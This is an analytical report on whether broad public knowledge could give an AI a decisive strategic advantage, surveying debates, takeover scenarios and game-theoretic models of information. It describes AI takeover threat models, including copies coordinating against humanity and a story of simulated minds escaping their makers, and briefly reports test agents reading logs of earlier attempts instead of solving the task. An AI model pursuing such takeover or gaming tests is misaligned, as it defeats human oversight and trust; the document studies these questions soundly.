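# Whether broad public knowledge, rather than reasoning ability, could give an AI a decisive strategic advantage

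## What the question asks

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all opposition combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outperform people at nearly every mental task. In the usual account of how an AI could provide such a lead, machines take over labour and research, growth speeds up, and wealth and technology are turned into military force. That account doesn't treat knowledge as a separate factor. Yet breadth of knowledge is where today's language models (AI systems trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason) most plainly differ from people. One model can answer questions on Hittite grammar, tax law and pump maintenance within the same minute, which no person can do. This report asks whether that breadth alone could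 give an AI a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose an AI trained on most of what people have published comes into conflict with a large state. None of the state's officials has read more than a small fraction of that literature, but they have unpublished war plans and intelligence files, engineers who have built the things the textbooks describe, and people in every port. They also have weapons and ministries that carry out orders. Would the AI win, and if so, would its broad knowledge be the reason?

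### A lead and a decisive lead

Bostrom's book defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes one AI system getting "so far ahead of all the others" that it obtains the advantage. On both accounts, whether an AI has the advantage depends on what its opponents can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

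Dominating human society is also harder than doing it terrible damage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) uses a separate term, "major strategic advantage", for a position strong enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, since an AI in that position could still lose.

A decisive strategic advantage requires a large enough lead over rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability and imagine a leader at level 30, which may well dominate a rival at level 15 but may not dominate one at level 29. If progress comes in small steps, there might never be a single step that lets the leader take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to quantify the gap. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point edge means winning about nine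 games in ten, and guessed that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state had at least that edge over the entire world of thirty years earlier, though he adds that he is no historian. But no state ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, and the great powers of the industrial era kept one another in check despite having leads over one another.

Some writers require that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage be willing to use it as well as able to. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder would plausibly use it, and discusses the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and some of its senior officers wanted a preventive war, which never happened. It is also unclear whether the United States could have won that war. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence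 7* (2014), one reader thought a quick bombing campaign could have brought world domination, and another replied that Russia had already recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Only ability matters for a question about knowledge, and Kokotajlo also sets aside whether the holder would decide to use the advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a use common in current debate, in which the holder stops every rival AI programme by threat or by force.

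A small model in Kokotajlo's post shows why public knowledge would be a strange source of such a lead. Each project in the model produces innovations and either publishes or hoards them. If *P* is the number of published innovations and *h* is the number a project hoards, that project can use *P* + *h*. Because every project can use *P*, it cancels when one project's total is subtracted from another's, and the gap between them is the difference between their hoards.

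However, the subtraction assumes that every project can use all of *P*, and people can't. An officer with a library card may have access to a million books, but she can't learn everything in them. The case for breadth therefore has to rest on an AI's ability to use more of *P* than people can. Most of that advantage disappears against a rival whose model learned from much the same text. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways a project that is behind could get such a model. It could steal the leader's model or "distil" it, which means training a new model on the old one's answers.

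### What there is to know

A bakery can illustrate the difference between public, secret, tacit and local knowledge. A sourdough recipe is public because it is in print, and anyone can look it up or train an AI on it. The price a rival bakery plans to offer for a hotel's bread contract is secret because the owner is deliberately withholding it. Knowing by touch when the dough has risen enough is tacit knowledge, a skill that bakers have but have not written down, and often could not. Local knowledge includes the fact that the flour van is late this morning and the left-hand oven is running hot. Nobody is hiding these facts, but only the people in the room know them.

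Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning by stressing the importance of local knowledge. His examples include the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, the estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week, and the person who has noticed a machine standing idle. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, but he denied that this was most of the knowledge a society uses, and he pointed to how much people still have to learn in any job after their theoretical training. Hayek wrote that if a planner had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but nobody ever has all of it.

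Hayek's example of the tin market also applies to opponents who act together. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage or where. So even if an AI knows more than each of its opponents, it may not know more than all of them connected by markets, armies and telephones.

Hayek's planner had to work from statistics. An AI connected to a firm's sensors, email and stock records would pick up much of the knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay with the man on the spot. But if the AI gained a decisive advantage that way, the advantage would come partly from local knowledge, which it got through access rather than from publications. Knowledge that isn't public can also become public, as when a leak reveals a secret or a good film of a baker's hands captures a little tacit knowledge.

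Knowledge breadth means how many facts and methods, across how many fields, an agent can recall and use. Reasoning capacity means how well the agent draws conclusions and makes plans from the information it has, and it includes the time the agent can spend thinking. Chess players, for example, differ in skill partly because of what they have studied and partly because of how well they reason. The means to act, such as money, machines, and people who follow orders, are separate from both.

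### How a language model comes by its knowledge

Developers first gather text. A program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) puts an English token at around 0.8 words. The model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next token. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the guess would be slightly better next time, and repeats this across the whole collection. Training stores facts in the weights because they improve the guesses. For example, a model can't reliably continue "the capital of Peru is" unless its weights in some way encode the answer, Lima.

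*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes MassiveText, a collection of about 5 trillion tokens of web pages, news, Wikipedia, computer code and some 20 million books. The average college-age person has encountered about 350 million words, according to a figure cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). At 0.8 words per token, MassiveText contains more than ten thousand times as many. The 2026 paper cautions against relying on such comparisons, because people encounter language as events happen around them, while models get only the raw text.

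"Most published work" overstates what models are trained on. A book on a shelf is public, but no model learns from it until somebody digitises it and a developer adds it to the training data. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which turned part of Harvard Library's collections into a dataset of 242 billion tokens, notes that the vast majority of training text comes from the English-speaking web. Developers also choose how often to draw on each source. In MassiveText, English Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens but nearly 3% of the sampling, while books make up about two thirds of the tokens but a quarter of the sampling.

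This is one reason why "trained on" does not mean "remembers". The other is that the weights are a fixed-size set of numbers, not a copy of the text, and training adjusts them to improve prediction across the whole collection. A model will firmly retain a fact that appears on a hundred thousand pages, but it may retain nothing of a fact that appears only in one footnote of one thesis in the training set. Experiments have measured how much models retain.

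Training data is collected up to a cut-off date, so the model's weights contain nothing about later events. Retrieval gets around this by having software search a document collection or the web while the model is answering, and add the passages it finds to the model's input. This can supply last week's news, as well as older details missing from the weights. But opponents can use search engines too, so the AI's remaining advantages are speed and a better chance of knowing what to look for.

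### Why knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate

Knowledge often substitutes for reasoning. If one student remembers the formula for the volume of a cone and another works it out, they get the same mark, and the examiner can't tell who remembered it. Similarly, much of what looks like quick thinking in an expert is memory of a similar case.

Reasoning can also recover some missing facts. Our baker has not seen the rival's bid, but she can estimate the lowest price the rival could accept because she knows the price of flour, the going wage and how many vans the rival runs. But if the rival picked the combination of the office safe at random, she cannot work it out from anything in print, however long she thinks.

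In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, separates skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which he defines as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience on tasks nobody prepared it for. Developers can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by building in the answers or adding training data. His example is a lookup table that stores many game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table will play any video game well, but it will be nearly helpless when the game is replaced with a different one. He also cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000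 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

In 2019, Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of the time were conceptually close to such tables. The distinction doesn't depend on that judgment.

A contest surely rewards skill wherever it came from, even if it came from a lookup table. Chollet himself accepts skill as the right measure when all anyone wants is to have the task done exactly as specified. But a struggle for power has no fixed specification. Broad knowledge should carry an agent about as far as the contest resembles the written record, and clever opponents have every reason to reduce that resemblance by looking for situations nobody has written about.

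Chollet concedes in a footnote that knowledge helps a system acquire new skills, so the line between what a system knows and how it learns is partly a matter of choice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Intelligence as Chollet defines it is also not quite the same as reasoning capacity, since a system might plan superbly with what it already has and still be slow to learn anything new.

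### Changing one factor at a time

So an observer who sees an AI win learns little about why it won. To find out, one can change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see who wins. Chollet compares two systems that have similar prior knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on unfamiliar tasks, and calls the one that ends up more skilled the more intelligent. One could likewise give two equally good reasoners libraries of different sizes, give the secret files to one of two equally well-read teams, or give the same written instructions to a novice and to somebody who has done the job for twenty years.

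The effects of knowledge and reasoning are easy to confuse in language models, because adding training text may improve a model's reasoning as well as its store of facts. A cleaner comparison keeps the weights fixed and either switches retrieval on and off or changes how long the model can think, for example from a second to an hour.

The effect of one factor can also depend on the level of the others, and no study design removes this problem. Suppose success equals breadth of knowledge multiplied by reasoning ability. Doubling either one doubles success, and setting either to zero reduces success to zero. The question of which one was responsible then has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a field owes its area to its length or its width.

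The answerable version of the question is whether breadth is enough when everything else is ordinary. To gain a decisive advantage from public knowledge alone, an AI would have to prevail over the combined opposition while reasoning no better than they do, with no secrets, no hands-on skill beyond theirs and no army of its own. The claim that breadth tips the balance between two sides that are otherwise about equal is much weaker, and evidence for it can easily be mistaken for evidence of the stronger claim.

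## The dispute over knowledge, intelligence and power

In the 1980s, some AI researchers came close to claiming that broad knowledge is enough for intelligence. They thought that intelligent behaviour depended mostly on knowledge, and that a machine that knew enough would need no clever new way of reasoning. Other writers have since argued that reasoning matters most, that a large enough number of ordinary minds would suffice, that power comes from trust and institutions, or that the world limits how much any mind can achieve. Not all of them were writing about decisive strategic advantage, but each view implies an answer to whether broad knowledge could provide one.

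### The case for knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, based their case on expert systems, programs that applied practitioners' rules of thumb to problems in one line of work. Their main example is Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each kind of atom forms cut the number to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry reduced it only to 1,074,648, but rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory measurement, left a single candidate. With one candidate left, the program's search method makes no difference. Getting the same speed-up without the chemistry would have required a machine about 43 million times as fast.

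On this view, problems are difficult because they have a vast number of possible answers. Specific knowledge eliminates most of the answers with little computation, while general methods of reasoning eliminate few. A person or program can also know methods of reasoning, so enough knowledge would include them. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed a "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", under which intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on any sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. But if every good way of thinking counts as knowledge, then knowledge is all that matters by definition, so the substantial claim is the one about facts and rules of thumb.

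Dendral is better evidence for the value of deep knowledge than of broad knowledge, since knowing an unrelated subject such as tax law would not have helped it find the molecule faster. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, a program's performance rises steeply until it matches an ordinary practitioner, which takes between 50 and 1,000 rules in many narrow tasks. Adding about the same number of rules again takes it much of the way to handling the rare cases, and after that each new piece of knowledge improves performance less.

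Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis holds that broad knowledge helps a program handle situations its rules don't cover. They imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People can fall back on general knowledge when their expertise runs out. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit, for example, can think of water pipes and look for the equivalent of a leak, or can just turn the device off and on a few times. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less hard evidence for this hypothesis than for the importance of specific knowledge. Although they championed knowledge, they also held that most of a system's power would still come from expertise in the task.

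Lenat was already building Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. He and Feigenbaum guessed that about a million entries would cover what a person knows, and that the job would take a decade, $50 million and two hundred person-years of work.

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that their architecture, the overall design of the mind, mattered less than most researchers supposed. He compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth trillions of dollars, yet nobody had a deep theory of why the city worked so well. He argued that a planner with a brilliant theory would not suddenly produce a city that made all others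 obsolete, because a city works well mostly by getting many details right. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he likewise describes intelligence as having many tools, none fully general.

If Hanson is right, a decisive lead is less likely, because abilities that consist of countless details usually come from a large community, and no single project gets far ahead of it. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people work. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them. Hanson also found it hard to see how Cyc could be very dangerous,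 "even if it knew a whole awful lot", as long as it could only draw conclusions and ask questions.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as well as before, whereas Cyc would lose nearly everything except a little mathematics. Hanson answered that scrambling every word a person heard would ruin their conversation too. Yudkowsky responded that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France" in the right order, but the chimpanzee still won't know that Paris is the capital of France, because it lacks the brain circuitry that turns such a string of words into knowledge.

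*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the debate's predictions about fifteen years later, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, since the best AI systems don't need its facts, but credits Hanson with expecting that future AI would owe its abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". A commenter on the same post thought this was too generous to Hanson, who seemed to expect engineers to build one skill at a time, while deep learning applies a general method to everything. Both readings seem fair, because language models got their knowledge and reasoning from the same training.

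Hanson also expected AI projects to share what their systems had learned, while Yudkowsky thought that two AIs would in effect think in different languages. The evidence clearly favors Hanson, because developers now routinely reuse one model's learned content in another. If that continues, a lead in knowledge won't last long.

### The case for reasoning

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker, one per second, and each flicker carries one bit of information. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which form a single picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. Physicists and cryptographers work on them for decades, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. They infer that they are living in a simulation whose makers are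 slow and not very bright. Eventually they trick the makers into giving them internet access, take control of some computers, and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. The escape takes three of the makers' days, during which the simulated people have half a billion years to think.

The simulated people stand for an AI, and their makers stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that a bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that human scientists fall far short of this limit. He concludes that a much better reasoner could learn from very little data what took people centuries of observation. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as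 its leading hypothesis.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) disputes the claim about the apple. titotal grants that the first few frames would reveal a great deal, such as that objects exist and move in three dimensions, but argues that frame 21 would add little to the first twenty. The frames also lack the information needed to single out the right theory. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. If two apples fall side by side without drifting together, masses appear not to attract each other. An observer who has never heard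 of the Earth could more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity on the difficulty of telling gravity from acceleration, so Yudkowsky's defenders could argue that the spaceship explanation partly supports his claim.

titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The post invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and to work out how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Both pictures are computer graphics, and the software that made them contains no theory of gravity of either Newton's or Einstein's kind.

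Defenders of the story answer that a program simulating general relativity is short, perhaps under a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. A reasoner that tried every short program would reach Einstein's theory fairly early. But it would also reach many other short programs that fit the same images, and it couldn't determine from the images which to believe. If "under consideration" only means being one of these programs, Yudkowsky may be right, but the AI couldn't build anything with the knowledge.

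A real AI wouldn't have to derive gravity from an apple, because it could read a physics textbook. The simulated people similarly read a handful of their makers' physics papers, and they learn more from the experiments than the makers had. Reasoning could plausibly turn public information into a private lead in this way. But textbooks don't contain an opponent's unpublished plans, and an AI may have no more than a few frames' worth of evidence about those. In the story, the simulated people also have an enormous amount of time, a network connection and a helper who can do physical work for them.

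### Numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, thinks that AI may not need superior intellect to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computing than running it for a while, so if developers built a system that could do roughly the same intellectual tasks as a person, the machines that trained it could then run a great many copies. If the copies came to outnumber people, acquired more resources and worked together against us, they could win even if no single copy was smarter than a capable human. Karnofsky compares them to skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

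Copies can also run fast. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. This scenario doesn't require a new kind of genius. However, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky ranks the quality of minds first, their size and speed second, and their number third.

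*Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that Karnofsky assumes the AIs would coordinate fluidly across their whole population. Large numbers achieve little without coordination, which is how small governments can rule large populations that dislike them. Copies of one model do start with some advantages in coordinating, since they can exchange memories directly and don't need to learn one another's habits.

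Broad knowledge makes it more useful to run many copies of an AI. In a human organisation, someone who needs a hydrologist has to find one, brief her and wait for her reply. Every copy of a language model already has whatever hydrology the model learned, so any copy can take over any job. But the copies also share the same gaps. If the model learned nothing about a particular harbour, running a thousand copies doesn't supply that knowledge, whereas a thousand people from different places are likely to include someone who knows the harbour.

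### Trust, authority and institutions

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

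Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump can do so much because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives him authority. AI developers train their systems on economically valuable tasks like coding, but skill at coding doesn't confer authority. Patel thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go have misled people about this because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He also points to Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire but did little for Trevithick himself. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

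In *Better without AI*, David Chapman points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Powerful technologies only began to accumulate a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from a rise in innate intelligence. This history bears on Yudkowsky's chimpanzee comparison, because people often reason that humans dominate chimpanzees by being smarter, so something smarter than humans would dominate humans. Chapman's argument is a good one against raw intelligence as the source of human power, but it is weaker against knowledge, since much of what accumulated was knowledge and an AI can now read a large part of it. Reading doesn't, however, give an AI the workshops, supply chains and laws that accumulated alongside that knowledge.

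In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. If they are right, it would be a long time before anyone connected an AI to a power grid or an army. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whatever the cautious ones do. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners briefly took it offline and then redeployed it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The example shows that some owners will tolerate an embarrassing failure, but not that a defence ministry would. In a race between states, though, the less careful ministry might set the pace.

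Patel's comparison with heads of state leaves open that intelligence may be an important ingredient of power, along with charisma, ambition and luck. Presidents aren't the cleverest people in their countries, but hardly any are unintelligent. One reader who replied to Patel on the EA Forum argued that people who understand physics usually aren't the ones who understand crowds, but that an AI with the right training could understand both. Thousands of copies of that AI could then pursue their goals together. On this view, social skill is one more capability an AI could have, and a society of copies could produce the spillovers that Patel credits to Britain.

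However, an AI could be skilled at winning trust and still not have it. A model may know everything in print about constitutional law and military psychology, but a general will still ignore its orders unless somebody with authority has told him to obey. Somebody with no standing can sometimes rely on allies who have it, as Cortés did with the Aztecs' local enemies, and an AI could try to work through a president or a company in the same way. If that worked, its knowledge would have helped it choose whom to approach and what to offer, but its power would still depend on its ally's authority.

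Hanson adds that people already live with something like superintelligences, namely large organisations, and that competition between them mostly keeps them tolerable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that AIs will be much more intelligent than any organisation today, so our success with organisations tells us very little. That reply assumes reasoning far beyond the human level, so it doesn't apply to an AI whose only advantage is broad public knowledge.

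### Limits set by the world

Some facts about the future may be out of reach for any mind. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this claim on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts for

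*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*)

days. The logarithm is what limits a superintelligence. If the error doubles daily, then measurements a thousand times more precise buy only ten extra days, and measurements a million times more precise buy twenty. Quantum physics also sets a minimum for *e*, so even a perfect instrument couldn't extend the forecast indefinitely. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the location's past climate.

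Heninger and Johnson don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. Anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. A superintelligence might find many more such regularities. In messier systems, though, even the averages can change unpredictably.

They suspect that human behaviour is partly unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people. This is the weakest part of their case. They have evidence that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but they admit that nobody knows how far this holds for the brain as a whole. A con artist can also manipulate a victim without predicting what the victim's neurons will do, or even the victim's exact words.

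Having to wait for information also limits what a thinker can do. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that a million people working on a cure for cancer wouldn't find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiment to try next. A brilliant reasoner could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow. Hayek's idle machine and half-empty steamer illustrate a difficulty separate from chaos. A distant AI won't know about them until somebody sends word, and by then the steamer may have sailed.

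Critics answer that an agent can steer events without predicting them. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader notes that people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Yudkowsky similarly describes optimisation in *My Naturalistic Awakening* as "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Chaos may even help, because it magnifies small pushes as well as small errors. An agent that knew a chaotic system well enough could move it a long way with very little force.

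Other readers in the discussion point out that a small push is only useful if the agent can predict its effects or keep correcting it, and that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system loses control of it. Opponents who are closer to the events and react faster can cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan. They can also make themselves unpredictable by making some decisions at random. One commenter suggests that a nature retreat might be enough to clear a manipulative AI's influence from somebody's mind.

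Steering is therefore a good answer to the claim that chaos makes superintelligence harmless, but it doesn't show that public knowledge is the source of power. The control systems that keep the plasma stable in an experimental fusion reactor aren't very intelligent and have no broad knowledge. They work because they have sensors and magnets in place and react very quickly.

### What would count as evidence

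If the case for knowledge is right, a model with a larger library should win more contests, even if it reasons no better. The gains would support the case for breadth only if they continued after the model had read everything on the contest's subject. If they stopped there, knowledge of one field would explain them, as it explained Dendral's success.

To support the case for reasoning, an AI must work out something its training data didn't contain. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI can independently rediscover a known scientific breakthrough, but this test is only meaningful if the AI hasn't already read about the breakthrough. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, avoids that problem by having AI agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of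 rediscovering the rules, which shows how easily a test of reasoning can become a test of access to information.

Karnofsky's argument would gain support if many copies of a mediocre system beat a much better single system at a task they couldn't divide into independent pieces. Easily divided tasks wouldn't test his argument, because they need hardly any coordination.

A good test of Patel's view would compare a weaker AI that acts with an official's backing with a stronger one that has none. If the weaker AI reliably gets more done, authority matters more than ability. An AI that started with no standing and persuaded people to give it lasting control over money or staff would be evidence against his view.

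If the world limits how much greater intelligence can help, better forecasters should outperform others on questions about next week but not on questions about the distant future, however long they think. This result alone wouldn't answer critics who argue that an AI could steer events without predicting them. Answering them would also require evidence that an AI can't control events it can't predict, even when it can watch them closely and intervene as often as it likes.

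## What information and computation are worth in a contest

In a real contest, it is hard to change what one side knows without also changing how it reasons. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can separate the two in a model, because whoever sets up the game decides what each player knows and how well each player reasons. A game with two sites and one guard is enough to calculate the value of knowledge and the value of reasoning.

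An attacker chooses between site A, worth 3, and site B, worth 1. The defender posts a single guard at one of them. Neither player sees the other's choice beforehand. The attacker gains the chosen site's value unless the guard is there, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

| Attacker's gain | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 3 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 |

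If the defender always guarded A, the attacker could hit B every time and gain 1. She does better by guarding A three times in four, at random. An attack on A then gains 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average, and an attack on B gains 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, so the attacker can't get more. His own best plan is to attack A only one time in four, since the guard is usually there. These plans form an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan, and the attacker gains 0.75 on average.

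### A lone decision maker

The value of a piece of information is the best expected result a player can get with it, minus the best the player can get without it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) applies this definition to games against Nature, where the other side, like the weather, doesn't react to what the player knows. Suppose the guard is a machine that stands at A on a random three days in four, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who is told each morning where it is standing hits the open site. He gains 1 on three days in four and 3 on the remaining day, an average of 1.5. Without the tip he can average only 0.75, so the tip is worth 0.75. If the tip is right only four times in five, he averages 1.2. If it is right only half the time, he averages 0.75 and the tip is worth nothing.

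David Blackwell proved in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) that a change to a source of information is guaranteed not to help with any decision if and only if it amounts to adding noise. A lone decision maker can't lose by receiving more information, because she can always ignore it.

Blackwell's result doesn't rank every pair of sources. If neither source is a noisier version of the other, each is more useful for some decisions. For example, a library covers chemistry and an intelligence file contains a guard's rota, and adding noise to either will not produce the other. Whether an AI that has read the library is better informed than a general who has read the file therefore depends on what they have to decide.

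Information is also worthless if it can't change what anyone does (Hirshleifer 1971, *The Private and Social Value of Information*). If site B held nothing, the attacker would go to A with or without the tip. Most of what a language model knows is worthless in this sense in any particular contest, although nobody can say in advance which part will matter.

### An opponent who responds

A human defender, unlike the machine, can react to a leak. If she doesn't notice it, she still guards A three-quarters of the time and the attacker still gets 1.5. But if she knows that he will see where the guard is, she always keeps it at A, because she would rather lose 1 than 3. The attacker then gets 1, and his tip is worth 0.25 instead of 0.75. This is one reason wartime codebreakers hid the fact that they were reading the enemy's messages.

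The tip can't lower the attacker's expected payoff below 0.75, even when the defender knows about it. He can ignore it and pick A one time in four, which earns 0.75 wherever she puts the guard. The same reasoning explains why more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, a general result included in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020). According to *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019), a player in such a game also benefits when the opponent's information gets worse. However, the attacker has to know how far to trust the tip. If the defender plants a false report that the guard is at B and the attacker believes it, he attacks A and gets nothing.

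A small leak can reveal a lot to an attacker who reasons well. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a defender has two guards for four sites, and the attacker can see whether site 1 has a guard. Without the leak, the defender breaks even. If she ignores the leak and always posts her guards in the same pairs, at sites 1 and 2 or at sites 3 and 4, the attacker can look at site 1 and work out which of the four sites are guarded. The defender then loses 4/3 on average. If she plans for the leak, she loses only 1/3. Her best plan is to always keep a guard at site 1, so that the attacker learns nothing by looking there.

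Finding the best plan is easy with four sites but seems to be hard in large games. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in the usual way of computing the plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case of it quickly. They also give a fast method for cases in which only a few sites can leak. A defender may therefore know that she has a leak and still lack the computing power to respond perfectly.

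### Information that hurts its holder

Most conflicts aren't zero-sum, since both sides can lose from a war or gain from a deal. In such conflicts, knowing more can leave a side worse off.

Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and they expect hail to destroy one of the two, with equal odds for each. Both are cautious, so they plan to sign an agreement to split the surviving crop, which guarantees each of them 50. Then one of them gets a perfect hail forecast, and her neighbour learns that she has it. He realises that she will sign only if the hail is going to hit her field, so he refuses. She now has an even chance of 100 or nothing, which she likes less than a certain 50. If he hadn't known about the forecast, it would have helped her, because she could have signed only when the hail was going to hit her field.

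Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that comparisons like this one are between two different games, because the neighbour's information changes as well as the farmer's when he hears about the forecast. Neyman proposes analysing a single larger game that includes both possibilities, and shows that a player whose information alone improves can't be worse off in equilibrium. On this view, the farmer loses because of what her neighbour knows about her, not because of the forecast itself.

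An announcement to everybody can do similar damage. Hirshleifer shows that a community of cautious traders would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading, because early news would add to their risks. *I Don't Want to Know!* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who gets it, helps only the player who doesn't, or harms both. People might therefore become reluctant to bargain with an AI that has a reputation for knowing everything.

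### What both sides can read

Hirshleifer's main example shows how much the value of a fact depends on who else has it. Everyone in his imaginary economy has 100 units of corn now, and next year will have 200 if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. If only one person learns that the harvest will be good, he sells his claims on bad-harvest corn, which he knows are worthless, and buys good-harvest claims with the money. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and everyone ends up with the 200 they would have had anyway.

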